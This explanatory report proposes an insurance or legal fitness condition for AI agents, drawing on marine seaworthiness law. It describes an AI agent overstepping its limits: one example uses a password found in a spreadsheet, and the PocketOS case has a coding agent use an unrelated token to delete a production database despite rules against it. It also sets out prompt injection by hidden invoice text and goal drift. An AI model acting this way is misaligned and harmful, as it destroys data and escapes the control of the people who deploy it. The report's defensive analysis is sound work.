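# A minimum fitness condition for deploying autonomous AI agents

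## AI agents, their failures, and the two legal questions

A minimum fitness condition would require anyone who deploys an AI agent to give it certain defenses, both at launch and for as long as it runs, or face legal or insurance consequences. The defenses most often discussed are resistance to malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads, enforced limits on what it can access, and monitoring for gradual departure from its goal. The idea borrows from marine insurance, where an owner who sends an unseaworthy ship to sea can lose the insurance on it. The condition is still a proposal, and no general law appears to impose an equivalent on AI agents. Companies that use them are subject to ordinary contract and negligence law and to the terms of their insurance policies.

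### What an AI agent is

The word "agent" has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, acknowledges in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. In this report, it means a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools.

A furniture wholesaler might hand its supplier payments to an AI agent. The agent reads suppliers' invoices from an inbox, checks them against the company's purchase records, and pays the ones that match through the bank's payment system. A chatbot could read the same invoice and tell a clerk whether it looked right, but the clerk would decide whether to pay it. The clerk could therefore catch a chatbot's mistake before any money moved, while the agent could pay an invoice by mistake without anyone checking it first.

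The model is only one part of this arrangement. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, each agent has its own language model, input stream, tools, permissions, outside data sources, memory and output stream. The deployment is this whole assembly, as configured and running. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent product. The wholesaler is the deployer, because it uses the agent in its own business and decides what it can access.

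The wholesaler also sets the agent's operating envelope, the tasks it may perform and the limits on them. Here the agent may pay known suppliers up to $10,000 per payment, using the bank details already on file, and must refer anything else to a person. A competitor might run the same model with no cap and full access to the company's files. Because the two deployments carry very different risks, a fitness condition has to apply to the deployment, not just the model.

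### Three ways the accounts agent can fail

The wholesaler's agent receives an email that looks like a routine invoice. Below the signature, white text on a white background says that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the agent should pay all open invoices to the new account. If the agent complies, the wholesaler has suffered a prompt injection, an attack that works through text placed in material the agent reads. The attack is possible because the model receives both its instructions and the email as text and cannot reliably separate instructions from data. The Frontier Model Forum calls this version indirect, to distinguish it from a user typing malicious instructions directly into the system.

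The same brief borrows the rule of thumb that an attacker is much more likely to get at private data when one agent has the "lethal trifecta" of access to that data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The accounts agent has all three because it reads the purchase records, opens mail from strangers, and can send mail and money.

Developers combine several measures to resist prompt injection. They train models to rank the deployer's instructions above text from other sources, and they add classifiers, smaller models that flag suspicious content. Both measures lower the odds of a successful attack. Some developers also design the system with fixed rules that prevent untrusted text from determining the agent's actions.

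The second failure can happen without an attacker. A payment to a genuine supplier fails because someone has locked that supplier's record. The agent searches the shared drive, finds an administrator's password in an old spreadsheet, unlocks the record, edits it and pays. Each step serves the task, but nobody at the wholesaler would have approved using the password or changing the record. The agent was able to exceed its intended limits because it had more access in practice than the company meant to give it.

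The defense against this is a sandbox, which is an enforced boundary on the files, networks and systems an agent can reach. If the records system blocks the agent's edits, supplier records are protected even when the model fails to follow an instruction never to edit them. The boundary also helps against prompt injection, because a deceived agent can do only as much damage as its access allows.

Goal drift is a slower failure, in which an agent moves away from its original goal over the course of a long task. On Monday the accounts agent pays invoices on time and checks each one against a delivery note. Then a supplier complains about a late payment, and the agent records in its memory that late payments are a serious problem. It pays an invoice whose delivery note is missing, then several more. By Thursday it pays every invoice on time without checking any of them. Every payment goes to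 a known supplier and stays under $10,000, so the sandbox allows them all.

Monitoring for goal drift means comparing the agent's actions over time with its original goal, and alerting a person or pausing the work when the two diverge. It depends on an execution record, a log of what the agent read, which tools it called, what approvals it had and what resulted. In practice, the three failures can overlap. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can store an injected instruction in memory and act on it in later rounds of work. To an outside observer, that could look much like drift.

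### The PocketOS deletion

A loss of the second kind happened on April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using Cursor, a coding agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine job in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes away from live data. The agent found a mismatch of login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host.

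The agent needed an API token for that, a string of characters that works as a password between programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed far more, including deleting live data. The agent sent a single command, which Railway's system ran without requiring confirmation. In nine seconds, the command deleted the production database and the backups Crane could see. His newest usable copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

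Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, who announced the recovery on Sunday. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab says the company keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. The lasting damage was therefore a weekend of disruption and a great deal of manual work. Some later retellings overstate the damage because they stop at the three-month-old backup and leave out the recovery.

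Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to narrow a token's powers. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access, and says that this token had the broadest and that the process for creating it did not make the right choice obvious. The disagreement matters for any fitness condition because, if narrower tokens existed, PocketOS could have met a requirement to limit the agent's access by choosing one. Otherwise, it could only have kept the token out of the agent's reach or changed hosts.

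The written rules in Crane's setup, which included an instruction against destructive commands, did not stop the agent from running one. When he asked the agent afterwards to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weaker evidence than that, because a model's explanation after the event is newly generated text and no substitute for a log. The agent's list does fit his account that the rules were in place. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them. The route the agent used had no such delay, but Railway has since added it. Abdelwahab remarks that an agent's interpretation of a task "can drift", though one wrong step in a short job is not goal drift in the sense used here.

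Cyber insurance may not cover a loss like PocketOS's, because nobody attacked the company. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that most cyber policies are written for a security event, such as a break-in or a theft of data by an employee, whereas an agent can cause a loss with access its owner gave it. (The article also mentions agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that escaped test environments and attacked companies.) Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) uses PocketOS as its example of a loss with "possibly no trigger". That is arguable, because the token was valid but nobody had given it to the agent for this purpose, and whether that counts as unauthorized access would depend on the wording of the policy.

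### The contract with the insurer

Even when a policy covers agents, its terms can remove that cover in different ways. Suppose the wholesaler's insurer cares about one defense, which is that a person approves every payment above $10,000.

The insurer can ask about this step on the application form. If the wholesaler says the step exists when it does not, the wholesaler has made a misrepresentation, which New York's statute, reproduced in Justia's *Representations by the Insured* (2018), defines as a false statement of past or present fact that helped to obtain the policy. The misrepresentation must also be material. Under the passage that the law firm MSEK quotes, that means the insurer would have refused to make the contract had it known the truth.

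An honest yes on the form describes only the day it was signed. An insurer that wants the approval step to stay in place all year can write a warranty into the policy, which is a promise by the insured that something is true or will remain true. The New York State Senate's *Warranty defined; effect of breach* (2014) defines a warranty as any term that makes the insurance depend on a fact that tends to reduce the risk of loss. Courts can read these terms strictly. The New York Appellate Digest's *"Warranty" Need Not Be Set Forth In Any Special Manner* describes a fire policy which warranted that the building's alarm would be "fully operational". The alarm was off when the fire started, so the insurer did not have to pay. By the same reasoning, the wholesaler would breach its warranty if an employee disabled the approval step on the afternoon of a fraud.

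English law used to be harsher still. According to the *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015), a breach released the insurer from then on, even if the insured later remedied it or it had no bearing on the loss. The Act now suspends cover until the insured remedies the breach.

A condition precedent is a term the insured must meet before the insurer has to pay. Conditions precedent overlap with warranties, which New York law defines by reference to them. As Gurses (2018) explains, some conditions precedent must be met before the contract exists, while others govern liability for a claim. For example, the wholesaler might have to hand over the agent's execution record for the disputed payment. If it cannot, the insurer may decline that claim, but the policy stays in force for later ones. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that calling a term a condition precedent does not make it one.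 If a court finds that the term is an ordinary condition, the insurer can only claim damages, which are rarely worth much because it has usually lost little.

An exclusion removes a kind of loss from cover, whatever precautions the insured took, and involves no promise. In January 2026 ISO, which drafts much of the standard policy wording in the United States, released a general liability exclusion for injury, property damage and advertising claims caused by generative AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Under such an exclusion, a wholesaler would be uninsured for these losses even if its agent was well defended.

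### The duty to people who are harmed

Negligence concerns the wholesaler's relationship with those its agent harms, rather than with its insurer. Suppose the accounts agent emails a supplier's bank details to a thief, who uses them. The supplier is not a party to the wholesaler's insurance contract, and its claim is against the wholesaler.

A&O Shearman's *AI liability* sets out the standard elements of negligence in English law. It summarises a July 2026 legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group that advises on how existing law applies to new technology. The supplier must show that the wholesaler owed it a duty of care and fell below the standard of care, and that this caused a loss that was sufficiently foreseeable. The standard is what a reasonable person in the wholesaler's position would have done, and courts will probably look to industry guidance,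 expert evidence and the testing a company carried out. If the parties have a contract, the taskforce expects it to settle most of the matter first.

The agent itself cannot be a defendant. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, James Li considers it beyond serious dispute that the law attributes an agent's acts to its owner. That identifies whom to sue, but it does not make the owner liable for everything the agent does. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong without being at fault, but Tom Whittaker points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that nobody can be vicariously liable for a machine, because it is not a legal person. The supplier therefore has to find fault in something the wholesaler did or failed to do, and a missing defense is an obvious candidate.

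According to Pinsent Masons, the taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm caused by an agent acting on its own, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. For misuse by bad actors, Whittaker reports that liability is unlikely unless the AI was obviously dangerous. Prompt injection falls somewhere between the two, since a criminal writes the email and the company's own agent acts on it. Few AI cases have reached the courts, and the taskforce's statement is an expert interpretation of the law that does not bind judges.

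### One omission, two questions

A missing defense raises two legal questions, whether the deployer loses its insurance and whether it was negligent, and the answers can easily differ. Coverage depends on the terms the deployer agreed with its insurer, while negligence depends on what a reasonable deployer would have done and whether anyone was harmed as a result.

If the wholesaler has warranted that a person approves large payments, and the agent sends $40,000 to a thief while the approval step is switched off, the insurer may have grounds to refuse the claim. No outsider has a negligence case, because the money was the wholesaler's own. If instead the policy has no term about sandboxes, and an agent with access to the whole shared drive leaks the suppliers' bank details, the suppliers can point to the missing sandbox as carelessness. The insurer may well still have to pay what the wholesaler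 owes them, because liability insurance exists largely to cover ordinary carelessness.

The two questions can also differ in whether causation must be shown. A supplier who blames a missing prompt injection filter must show that the filter would have made a difference, which it cannot do if the real cause was goal drift. Under a strict warranty in older English law, the insurer could have refused to pay because the filter was missing, without showing any connection to the loss.

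In the PocketOS case, the company could claim its own costs from its insurer if it had insurance that covered such an event. The insurer would ask whether any policy term dealt with the token. The rental businesses would rely first on their contracts with PocketOS. A traveler left at the counter without a car would have no contract with the company and would have to sue for negligence. If the court found that PocketOS owed the traveler a duty at all, it would ask whether a reasonable software company would have left the token where a coding agent could find it.

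## Seaworthiness, the insurance rule the idea comes from

English marine law has long let insurers refuse claims on ships that sailed unfit. In 1781 Lord Mansfield said that a ship must be seaworthy when it first sails on an insured voyage but need not remain so throughout. He cited no authority, as So and Sooksripaisarnkit (2021) point out in *Seaworthiness and Autonomous Ships*, but Baron Parke stated the rule more fully in 1839, and Parliament wrote it into section 39 of the *Marine Insurance Act 1906*. Canada's *Marine Insurance Act* (1993) has almost the same rule.

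### What section 39 requires

The Act treats two kinds of policy differently. A voyage policy insures a ship from one place to another, while a time policy insures it for a set period, commonly a year. Most of section 39 concerns voyage policies.

Under subsection (1), every voyage policy contains a warranty that the ship is seaworthy when the voyage begins. The warranty is implied, so it is part of the contract even though nobody wrote it down. The ship must be seaworthy for "the particular adventure insured", so a ferry that is seaworthy for a trip across a harbor could be unseaworthy for the Atlantic.

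Under subsection (2), a ship that is in port when its insurance starts has to be fit, at that moment, only for the ordinary perils of the port. Subsection (3) applies to voyages with different stages. If a ship travels down a river and then out to sea, and needs extra crew or equipment for the sea, it must have them by the time the sea stage begins.

Under subsection (4), a ship is seaworthy when it is reasonably fit, in every respect, for the "ordinary perils of the seas" of the insured voyage. *Implied warranties and the case for a separate regime for marine insurance*, a textbook chapter from i-law, describes how Mr Justice Mustill applied this definition to the weather. A seaworthy ship must cope with favorable weather and with "adverse" weather, at the bad end of what the owner could foresee. It need not survive abnormal weather beyond that range.

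The voyage warranty is strict. The same chapter describes an old case in which an owner had his ship surveyed and, he thought, fully repaired. The ship had a hidden defect, so the insurer did not have to pay. In another case, a ship sailed with a faulty boiler and was lost after the boiler had been repaired. Again the insurer did not have to pay, although under the Insurance Act 2015 the repair would now restore the cover. The warranty applies only at the start of the voyage, so a ship that becomes unseaworthy in mid-ocean does not breach it.

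Subsection (5) is much more lenient for time policies, which contain no implied warranty of seaworthiness. According to Insurance Law Monthly's *The Sea Star*, the insurer must instead prove that the ship was unseaworthy when it went to sea, that this caused the loss, and that the insured was "privy" to the unseaworthiness, meaning that the insured knew about it.

The case behind that article shows how hard it is to prove what an owner knew. In May 1990 a fire broke out aboard the *Star Sea*. The master waited about two and a half hours before using the carbon dioxide system, which failed to put the fire out. The insurers argued that the ship was unseaworthy because the master was incompetent and the dampers were defective, and that the owners had turned a blind eye to both. In the House of Lords' *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001), Lord Clyde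 accepted that a blind eye can count as knowledge, but only if the owner has "a suspicion of a truth about which you do not want to know" and refuses to investigate. The insurers lost because nobody had shown that the owners suspected anything. The judge in *The Gloria* (1935) had already said that merely omitting precautions does not make an owner privy to what they would have revealed.

### The prudent owner

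Courts usually decide whether a ship was reasonably fit by asking what a careful owner would have done. The ship must have the fitness that an ordinary, careful and prudent owner would require at the start of the voyage, given all its probable circumstances. If the ship had a defect, the court asks whether such an owner would have insisted on a repair before sailing "had he known of it". The test first appeared in a 1900 edition of Carver's treatise on carriage by sea, and Mr Justice Channell adopted it in *McFadden v Blue Star Line* (1905). The UK Supreme Court traced this history in *The CMA CGM Libra* (2021).

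Those last words make the real owner's ignorance irrelevant. The owner who believed his repairs were complete still loses, because a prudent owner who knew of the hidden defect would have fixed it. Both *McFadden* and *Libra* concerned carrying cargo, but seaworthiness means the same thing in insurance, according to i-law.

The standard a prudent owner would require depends on the ship, the cargo and the route, and a winter crossing may call for more than the same crossing in summer. The standard also rises over time with improvements in shipbuilding, equipment and navigation, as the *Libra* judgment notes.

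Seaworthiness covers more than the hull. A ship can be unseaworthy because it carries too little fuel or medicine, or because the crew have no walkie-talkies to communicate with the master. The crew must also be large and skilled enough, although a competent crew that is careless on the day does not make a ship unseaworthy. In *Standard Oil Co of New York v Clan Line Steamers* (1924), the owners of an unusually built ship knew that it needed water ballast to stay stable but did not tell the master. It sank with all its cargo, and the House of Lords held that it was unseaworthy because the master lacked proper instructions. In *Libra*, the fault was in the passage plan. The officers of a container ship had left out a warning about unreliable charted depths, and the ship ran aground leaving the Chinese port of Xiamen in 2011.

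Not every defect makes a ship unseaworthy. An overloaded ship that could not pass through the Panama Canal was still seaworthy, even though a prudent owner would have corrected the loading, because the error caused only delay and expense. An open porthole does not make a ship unseaworthy if the crew can reach it and would reasonably be expected to close it before the water rises, but it does if cargo blocks the way to it.

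### The American rule

American hull insurance, which covers the ship itself, follows a different rule for time policies. Under *Saskatchewan Government Insurance Office v. Spot Pack* (1957), a federal appeals decision from the Fifth Circuit, the ship must be seaworthy when the insurance begins. If it is not, the whole policy is void, as the First Circuit confirmed in *Great Lakes Insurance SE v. Andersson* (2023). After that, the owner must not, through bad faith or neglect, knowingly let the ship leave port unseaworthy. If the owner breaches this later duty, the insurer can refuse to cover only the losses that the unseaworthiness caused.

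The fishing vessel *Spot Pack* burned and sank in April 1954. A repaired circuit breaker was on board but uninstalled, because the master and engineer had decided to wait until they next reached Miami. The insurer could not prove that the missing breaker had caused the fire or that anyone in management ashore knew it was still uninstalled, and the court refused to hold that the owner should have checked. Judge Brown asked "who was to check the checker?" if owners had to check on their masters, and he warned against running a ship from "a swivel chair in some remote skyscraper office."

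### Cyber defenses and ships without crews

In *Can Cyber Risk Challenge Traditional Concepts such as Seaworthiness?*, the shipping lawyers Parsons and Clark (2017) considered how the seaworthiness test would apply to a ship that hackers could attack. They concluded that a court would ask what a prudent owner would have done, given what the industry knew at the time. Shipping bodies and the International Maritime Organization had both published cybersecurity guidelines in 2016, so doing nothing was already becoming hard to excuse. Parsons and Clark expected courts to look for crew training and systems to manage cyber risk, but they knew of no case directly on point.

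One of their examples closely resembles the wholesaler's problem. Hackers broke into the accounts systems of a ship operator and its brokers, changed two digits of a bank account number, and intercepted the emails when someone queried the payment. Seaworthiness may not cover such a case, since a weakness in an office's accounts system is not obviously a defect in a ship.

Navigation software is closer to what seaworthiness has traditionally covered. In *Andersson*, a yacht's electronic charts were out of date and did not show a breakwater in the Dominican Republic. WorkBoat's *Defining seaworthiness in a digital age* concludes from the case that seaworthiness can include keeping electronics up to date, although the yacht's owner won.

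So and Sooksripaisarnkit consider ships that need no crew. They would keep the existing doctrine as long as sailors remain aboard, but expect those sailors to know more about computers. If people ashore control a crewless ship, they argue, fitness should include the competence of those controllers and the condition of their equipment, which surveyors did not inspect when the paper was written. For a ship that AI steers by itself, they want judges to examine the algorithms, and they want the law to require transparent and explainable ones. Otherwise, they say, a court could not tell whether the system was fit or whether its owner had fixed a breach.

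That last proposal would hold software to a standard that nobody applies to sailors. Courts can't read a captain's mind, so they assess competence from training, experience and conduct. They could also assess an AI navigator from its test results, though good results in calm conditions are weak evidence of how it would respond to someone trying to deceive it.

### From the ship to the agent

Most parts of the seaworthiness rule have a recognizable counterpart in an AI deployment.

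| Ship | AI agent | The wholesaler's accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Voyage | Task within its operating envelope | Paying known suppliers up to $10,000 |
| Stage | Step that needs new access or approval | Moving from reading invoices to sending money |
| Hull and equipment | Sandbox, tools and filters | A records system that blocks the agent's edits |
| Crew | Model and the people overseeing it | The model, and the clerk who handles referred payments |
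| Charts and passage plan | Instructions and data | Payment rules and the bank details on file |
| Ordinary perils | Known attacks and foreseeable errors | A false change of bank details in an invoice |

The case law's distinction between an incompetent crew and a careless one also helps in judging agents. No model resists every malicious instruction, so if every successful attack proved unfitness, no agent would be insurable. A model that is fooled once by a clever forgery is like a good sailor who makes a careless mistake, whereas one that regularly obeys hidden text in invoices lacks the skill for the job. *Standard Oil* also has a parallel. If the wholesaler knows that a certain supplier only ever changes its bank details by telephone, but leaves this out of the agent's instructions, the deployment is unfit however good the model is.

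Mustill's classification of weather gives "ordinary perils" a workable meaning for agents. Hiding text by making it white on a white background is comparable to adverse weather, which is unpleasant but entirely foreseeable. A technique that no researcher had described before the loss would be comparable to abnormal weather, and an agent could fall for it and still have been fit.

PocketOS would probably fail the prudent-owner test. A careful owner who knew that a token could delete live data would not have left it in a file that a coding agent could read. Under the voyage rule, it would not matter whether anyone at the company actually knew the token could do this, but under the time-policy rule that might decide the case.

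### Where the comparison fails

A ship has a moment of departure, but the accounts agent may have none after its first day. The voyage warranty applies at departure because of the owner's control over the ship. The marine scholar Barış Soyer, whom i-law cites, explains the warranty by the fact that the insured usually has possession of the ship before it sails and can make it fit. At a 1921 conference on the rules for carrying cargo, Sir Norman Hill argued on behalf of British shipowners that the duty should end at departure, since otherwise an owner would be in breach whenever a pilot put the ship on the rocks. A deployer can pause an agent at any time, inspect it and restart it, so there is much less reason to end the duty at launch.

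The deployer may also lose control in a way that shipowners do not, because a developer can change the model behind an agent by remote update. The rule on stages would help if each update began a new stage, but a deployer, unlike a captain leaving a river for the sea, may not learn until later that a new stage has begun. Cargo insurance has dealt with a similar problem. Policies on goods imply a warranty that the ship is fit to carry them, but the owner of the goods usually cannot check. According to Soyer, quoted by So and Sooksripaisarnkit, almost all cargo policies therefore waive the warranty unless the insured or its employees knew of the unfitness. For the same reason, a fitness condition should concentrate on what the deployer controls, such as access limits, approvals and, where the deployer has a choice, whether to accept an update.

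The biggest difference is that an agent's attackers can look for weak points and improve their methods after each attempt, while a storm cannot. Marine policies have always covered hostile people as well as weather, and the policy in *Spot Pack* still listed "Pirates, Rovers, Assailing Thieves" among its perils. But a pirate had to catch each ship separately. Someone who finds wording that deceives a popular model can email it to thousands of companies by the end of the day, and an attack that was abnormal on Monday may be ordinary by Friday. The prudent-owner test takes account of new knowledge, but only what is known when the voyage starts. For an agent that started work in January, this would leave out most of what matters by December.

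### Is the time-policy rule a better model?

The time-policy rule is closer to what agents need in its timing and its treatment of causation. Businesses usually buy insurance for a period, and the agent works throughout it. Automatic renewal does not change this, because the Court of Appeal held in *Cia Maritima San Basilio SA v Oceanus Mutual Underwriting Association (Bermuda) Ltd* (1976) that cover rolling over from year to year was still a time policy. Requiring a causal link is also fairer, because a wholesaler with no monitoring for goal drift could still claim for a single fraudulent payment that such monitoring would never have caught.

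However, subsection (5) is a poor model for how to treat knowledge. Under the reasoning in *The Gloria*, a deployer that never tested its agent would keep its cover because it knew of no weaknesses, while one that tested, found a weakness and kept running the agent as it looked for a fix would risk losing its cover. A rule meant to encourage defenses would then give deployers a reason not to test. Outside inspection partly solves this problem in shipping, and a surveyor had examined the *Star Sea* before it sailed, but a company can launch an agent without any outside inspection.

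The American version partly solves this problem, because it requires fitness when cover begins and penalizes some neglect afterwards. But the court in *Spot Pack* limited that neglect to cases where managers were personally involved, reasoning that an owner may trust a competent master. The master in that case was licensed, experienced and in command. Judge Brown's objection to checking is much weaker for an AI agent, which holds no license and whose deployer, though in a remote office, often has a log of every command.

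The better adaptation would keep the causal link and the continuing period, but replace actual knowledge with what the deployer knew or would have learned from reasonable checks. It would also need an equivalent of the moment when a ship "is sent to sea", which could be each launch, each restart after an update and each grant of new access. This goes well beyond section 39, so it would require a new rule.

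### How such a condition could become law

A legislature could enact the fitness condition in a statute that applies to every insurance policy covering an agent, including policies whose drafters never considered agents. The statute could also set the consequences of a breach. When Parliament passed the Marine Insurance Act in 1906, it could codify more than a century of court decisions on seaworthiness. No comparable body of decisions exists for AI agents, so the task would be harder for a legislature now. The Act has remained workable because it requires reasonable fitness and lets courts decide what equipment that involves. A statute that listed particular filters could be out of date before the first case under it reached trial.

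A court could instead imply the condition into existing policies, but this is the hardest route. In *Marks and Spencer Plc v BNP Paribas Securities Services Trust Company (Jersey)* (2015), a tenant that had ended its lease early wanted to recover rent it had paid in advance. The lease gave it no such right, and the UK Supreme Court declined to imply one. An English court will imply a term only if the contract would not work commercially without it (the "business efficacy" test) or if the term is so obvious that it goes without saying. Estates Gazette reports that the court judges this as a reasonable reader would have at the time of the contract, and that its approach remains "highly restrictive".

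Suppose the wholesaler's policy covers fraud and has no term about prompt injection. The policy works without one, since the insurer collects a premium and pays for fraud. The insurer could have asked about defenses on the application form or charged more for a risky agent. The missing term isn't obvious either. The insurer might say that of course the agent had to resist malicious instructions, and the wholesaler could reply that it was paying to insure exactly that risk. Even if both agreed that some resistance was required, they would still have to settle how much, and by what test. A defense that became standard halfway through the policy year would be irrelevant, because the reasonable reader interprets the policy as of its start.

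Judges implied a promise of seaworthiness into a whole class of contracts as a matter of law, rather than to fill a gap in one agreement. Lord Ellenborough, explaining the equivalent promise by carriers in 1804, said that "every reason of sound policy and public convenience requires it". An insurer could ask a modern court to do the same for AI agents. That would be a bold step, since shipowners and insurers had a shared understanding of a fit ship and nobody yet has one of a fit agent. Home and car insurance contain no implied warranty like the one for ships, though both are far older than AI agents.

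Express policy wording is the most practical route, because an insurer can introduce it at the next renewal. Boat insurers already use such wording. The policy in the First Circuit's *Underwriters at Lloyd's v. LaBarca* (2001) required the owner to keep the boat seaworthy "at all times" and separately excluded losses from poor maintenance. The boat sank at its berth after the owner left the air conditioning running with two seawater hoses unsealed, and the insurers did not have to pay. Such terms can be severe. In the dispute behind the US Supreme Court's *Great Lakes Insurance SE v. Raiders Retreat Realty Co., LLC* (2024), a yacht ran aground and the insurer refused to pay because of the yacht's fire equipment.

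Insurers take a risk when they rely on the implied warranty for detailed requirements. The policy in *Andersson* covered Florida, the Bahamas and the Caribbean, and the insurer argued that the implied warranty required up-to-date charts for all of them. The First Circuit found no support for this. The warranty has more than two centuries of case law and still does not specify which charts an owner must carry, so an insurer that wants an AI agent to have a particular filter or access limit will have to write it into the policy.

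## How the condition could be written

Whoever writes a fitness condition, whether an insurer or a legislature, must decide how specific to make it. They can set a general standard, such as "reasonably fit", or list the controls an agent must have. They can also state the results the controls must achieve and name some accepted ways of achieving them.

### Three drafting methods

Under a general standard, the wholesaler's policy might require its accounts agent to be "reasonably fit for the work it is authorized to do". This wording applies to hidden text in an invoice, to the administrator's password in the old spreadsheet, and to attacks nobody has thought of yet. The insurer would not have to rewrite the standard as defenses improve. But the wholesaler cannot tell from it whether it needs a filter for hidden text. It might find out only after a loss, when each side's expert tells a court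 what a reasonable company would have done.

A fixed list removes most of this doubt. The policy might require a prompt injection filter, a person's approval for payments above $10,000, and a year of logs. The insurer could check all of this in an afternoon, but the wholesaler could comply with every item and still have poor protection. The filter might miss most attacks, and the person approving payments might approve them without reading them, which the Frontier Model Forum warns can create "the illusion of oversight". Nothing on the list would have kept the agent away from the administrator's password. The list could also penalize a company with better defenses. If the payment system ignores any bank details that arrive by email, a filter adds little, but a wholesaler without one would be in breach.

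A policy based on outcomes might require that no text from outside the company can change which account receives a payment. The wholesaler would comply automatically if it used an accepted method, such as taking bank details from a file that the agent cannot edit. It could also use a different method if it showed that the method worked equally well. Companies could therefore be certain of complying without being limited to the accepted methods. But someone has to write those methods, keep them current, and judge the alternatives.

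The European Union has found this difficult. Its AI Act sets out broad requirements for high-risk systems and leaves the detail to harmonized technical standards. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the European Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and expected them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

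The best choice for an insurance policy still seems to be a condition that states the required outcomes and lists accepted methods of achieving them. A company that could lose its cover needs to know in advance what will satisfy the insurer, and an insurer can revise its accepted methods at each renewal without waiting for a committee. A legislature could put the outcomes in a statute and have a regulator maintain the methods. In either case, companies may come to treat the accepted methods as the only safe ones, and the condition would then work much like a fixed list.

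### The deployment and its operating envelope

Applying the condition to the model alone would require the least testing, because a laboratory could test a model once and thousands of deployers could rely on the result. But no test of the model could have revealed the danger at PocketOS, where the agent could read a file containing a powerful token.

*Response to Consultation*, by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), argues for assessing the whole deployment. AIUC sent it in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, for its consultation on how financial institutions should adopt AI. AIUC develops a private standard for agents, AIUC-1, and issues the certificates, so it stands to gain if more companies need outside assessments. It discloses this commercial interest and says it kept its recommendations vendor-neutral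 for that reason.

AIUC accepts that a developer's certificates and test results are useful, but says they cannot show that a particular agent is set up properly. It would assess the model version together with the agent's instructions, data, memory, tools, credentials, spending limits and human approvals. Not every test need be repeated for every customer. The wholesaler could use the developer's results on how well the model resists hidden instructions, and concentrate its own testing on permissions and payment limits.

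An assessor also needs to know what the agent is supposed to do. AIUC uses the term "operating envelope" for everything a company has authorized, including the agent's goals, tasks, users, data, tools, counterparties and limits. The envelope also covers the approvals the agent needs, the conditions for monitoring it, and the rules for referring a problem to a person. For the accounts agent, a written envelope would list the invoice inbox and purchase records as its data and the known suppliers as its counterparties. It would also set the $10,000 limit and specify which clerk handles everything else.

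The envelope defines what the agent must be fit for, as the voyage does for a ship in marine insurance. The company still needs a sandbox to enforce the written envelope.

### AIUC's eight control outcomes

AIUC proposed eight outcomes for financial institutions that use agents. They also work reasonably well for a furniture wholesaler.

| Outcome proposed by AIUC | What it could mean for the accounts agent |
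|---|---|
| Each agent has its own identity and only the access its task requires | The agent's login opens the invoice inbox and purchase records, but not the shared drive |
| The agent uses only approved tools and actions, with logs and, where appropriate, limits on rate or value | It can send payments but cannot install or run other programs |
| Actions with serious consequences have safeguards that match the risk | A clerk approves any payment above $10,000 |
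| The system prevents or detects prompt injection, manipulation through memory, and unauthorized growth in the agent's scope or powers | The payment system rejects bank details that arrive by email |
| Monitoring covers the sequence and consequences of actions as well as the final output | An alert tells a clerk when payments lack delivery notes |
| Staff can pause or restrict the agent, and test that this works | A clerk can cut off its access to the bank |
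| Tests before launch and at intervals cover attacks, misuse of tools, data leaks and recovery | The company sends the agent fake invoices containing hidden text |
| Execution records allow an investigator to reconstruct events | The log shows which email led to which payment |

The outcome on prompt injection is too weak for payments that the bank cannot reverse, because a system that "prevents or detects" an attack could satisfy it by noticing a forged invoice after the money had gone. A policy should require prevention for these payments. None of the eight outcomes mentions goal drift by name, although monitoring the sequence of actions would catch an agent that had stopped checking delivery notes.

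AIUC wrote the list as a summary of good practice, so it is too general to copy into an insurance policy. Its example of an agent that issues refunds is closer to what a policy needs. In that example, the agent must use only approved tools and stay within its limits. The company proves this with its tool settings, transaction limits and records of tool use, and an independent tester tries to make the agent break the rules. Human approval is optional.

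### What existing documents require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding law but does not apply yet. It requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The duty falls on the "provider", roughly the developer, while deployers have separate duties under Article 26, such as following the provider's instructions. A July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to European Parliament Research. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone high-risk uses. Paying furniture suppliers is unlike any of these, so Article 15 will probably never cover the accounts agent.

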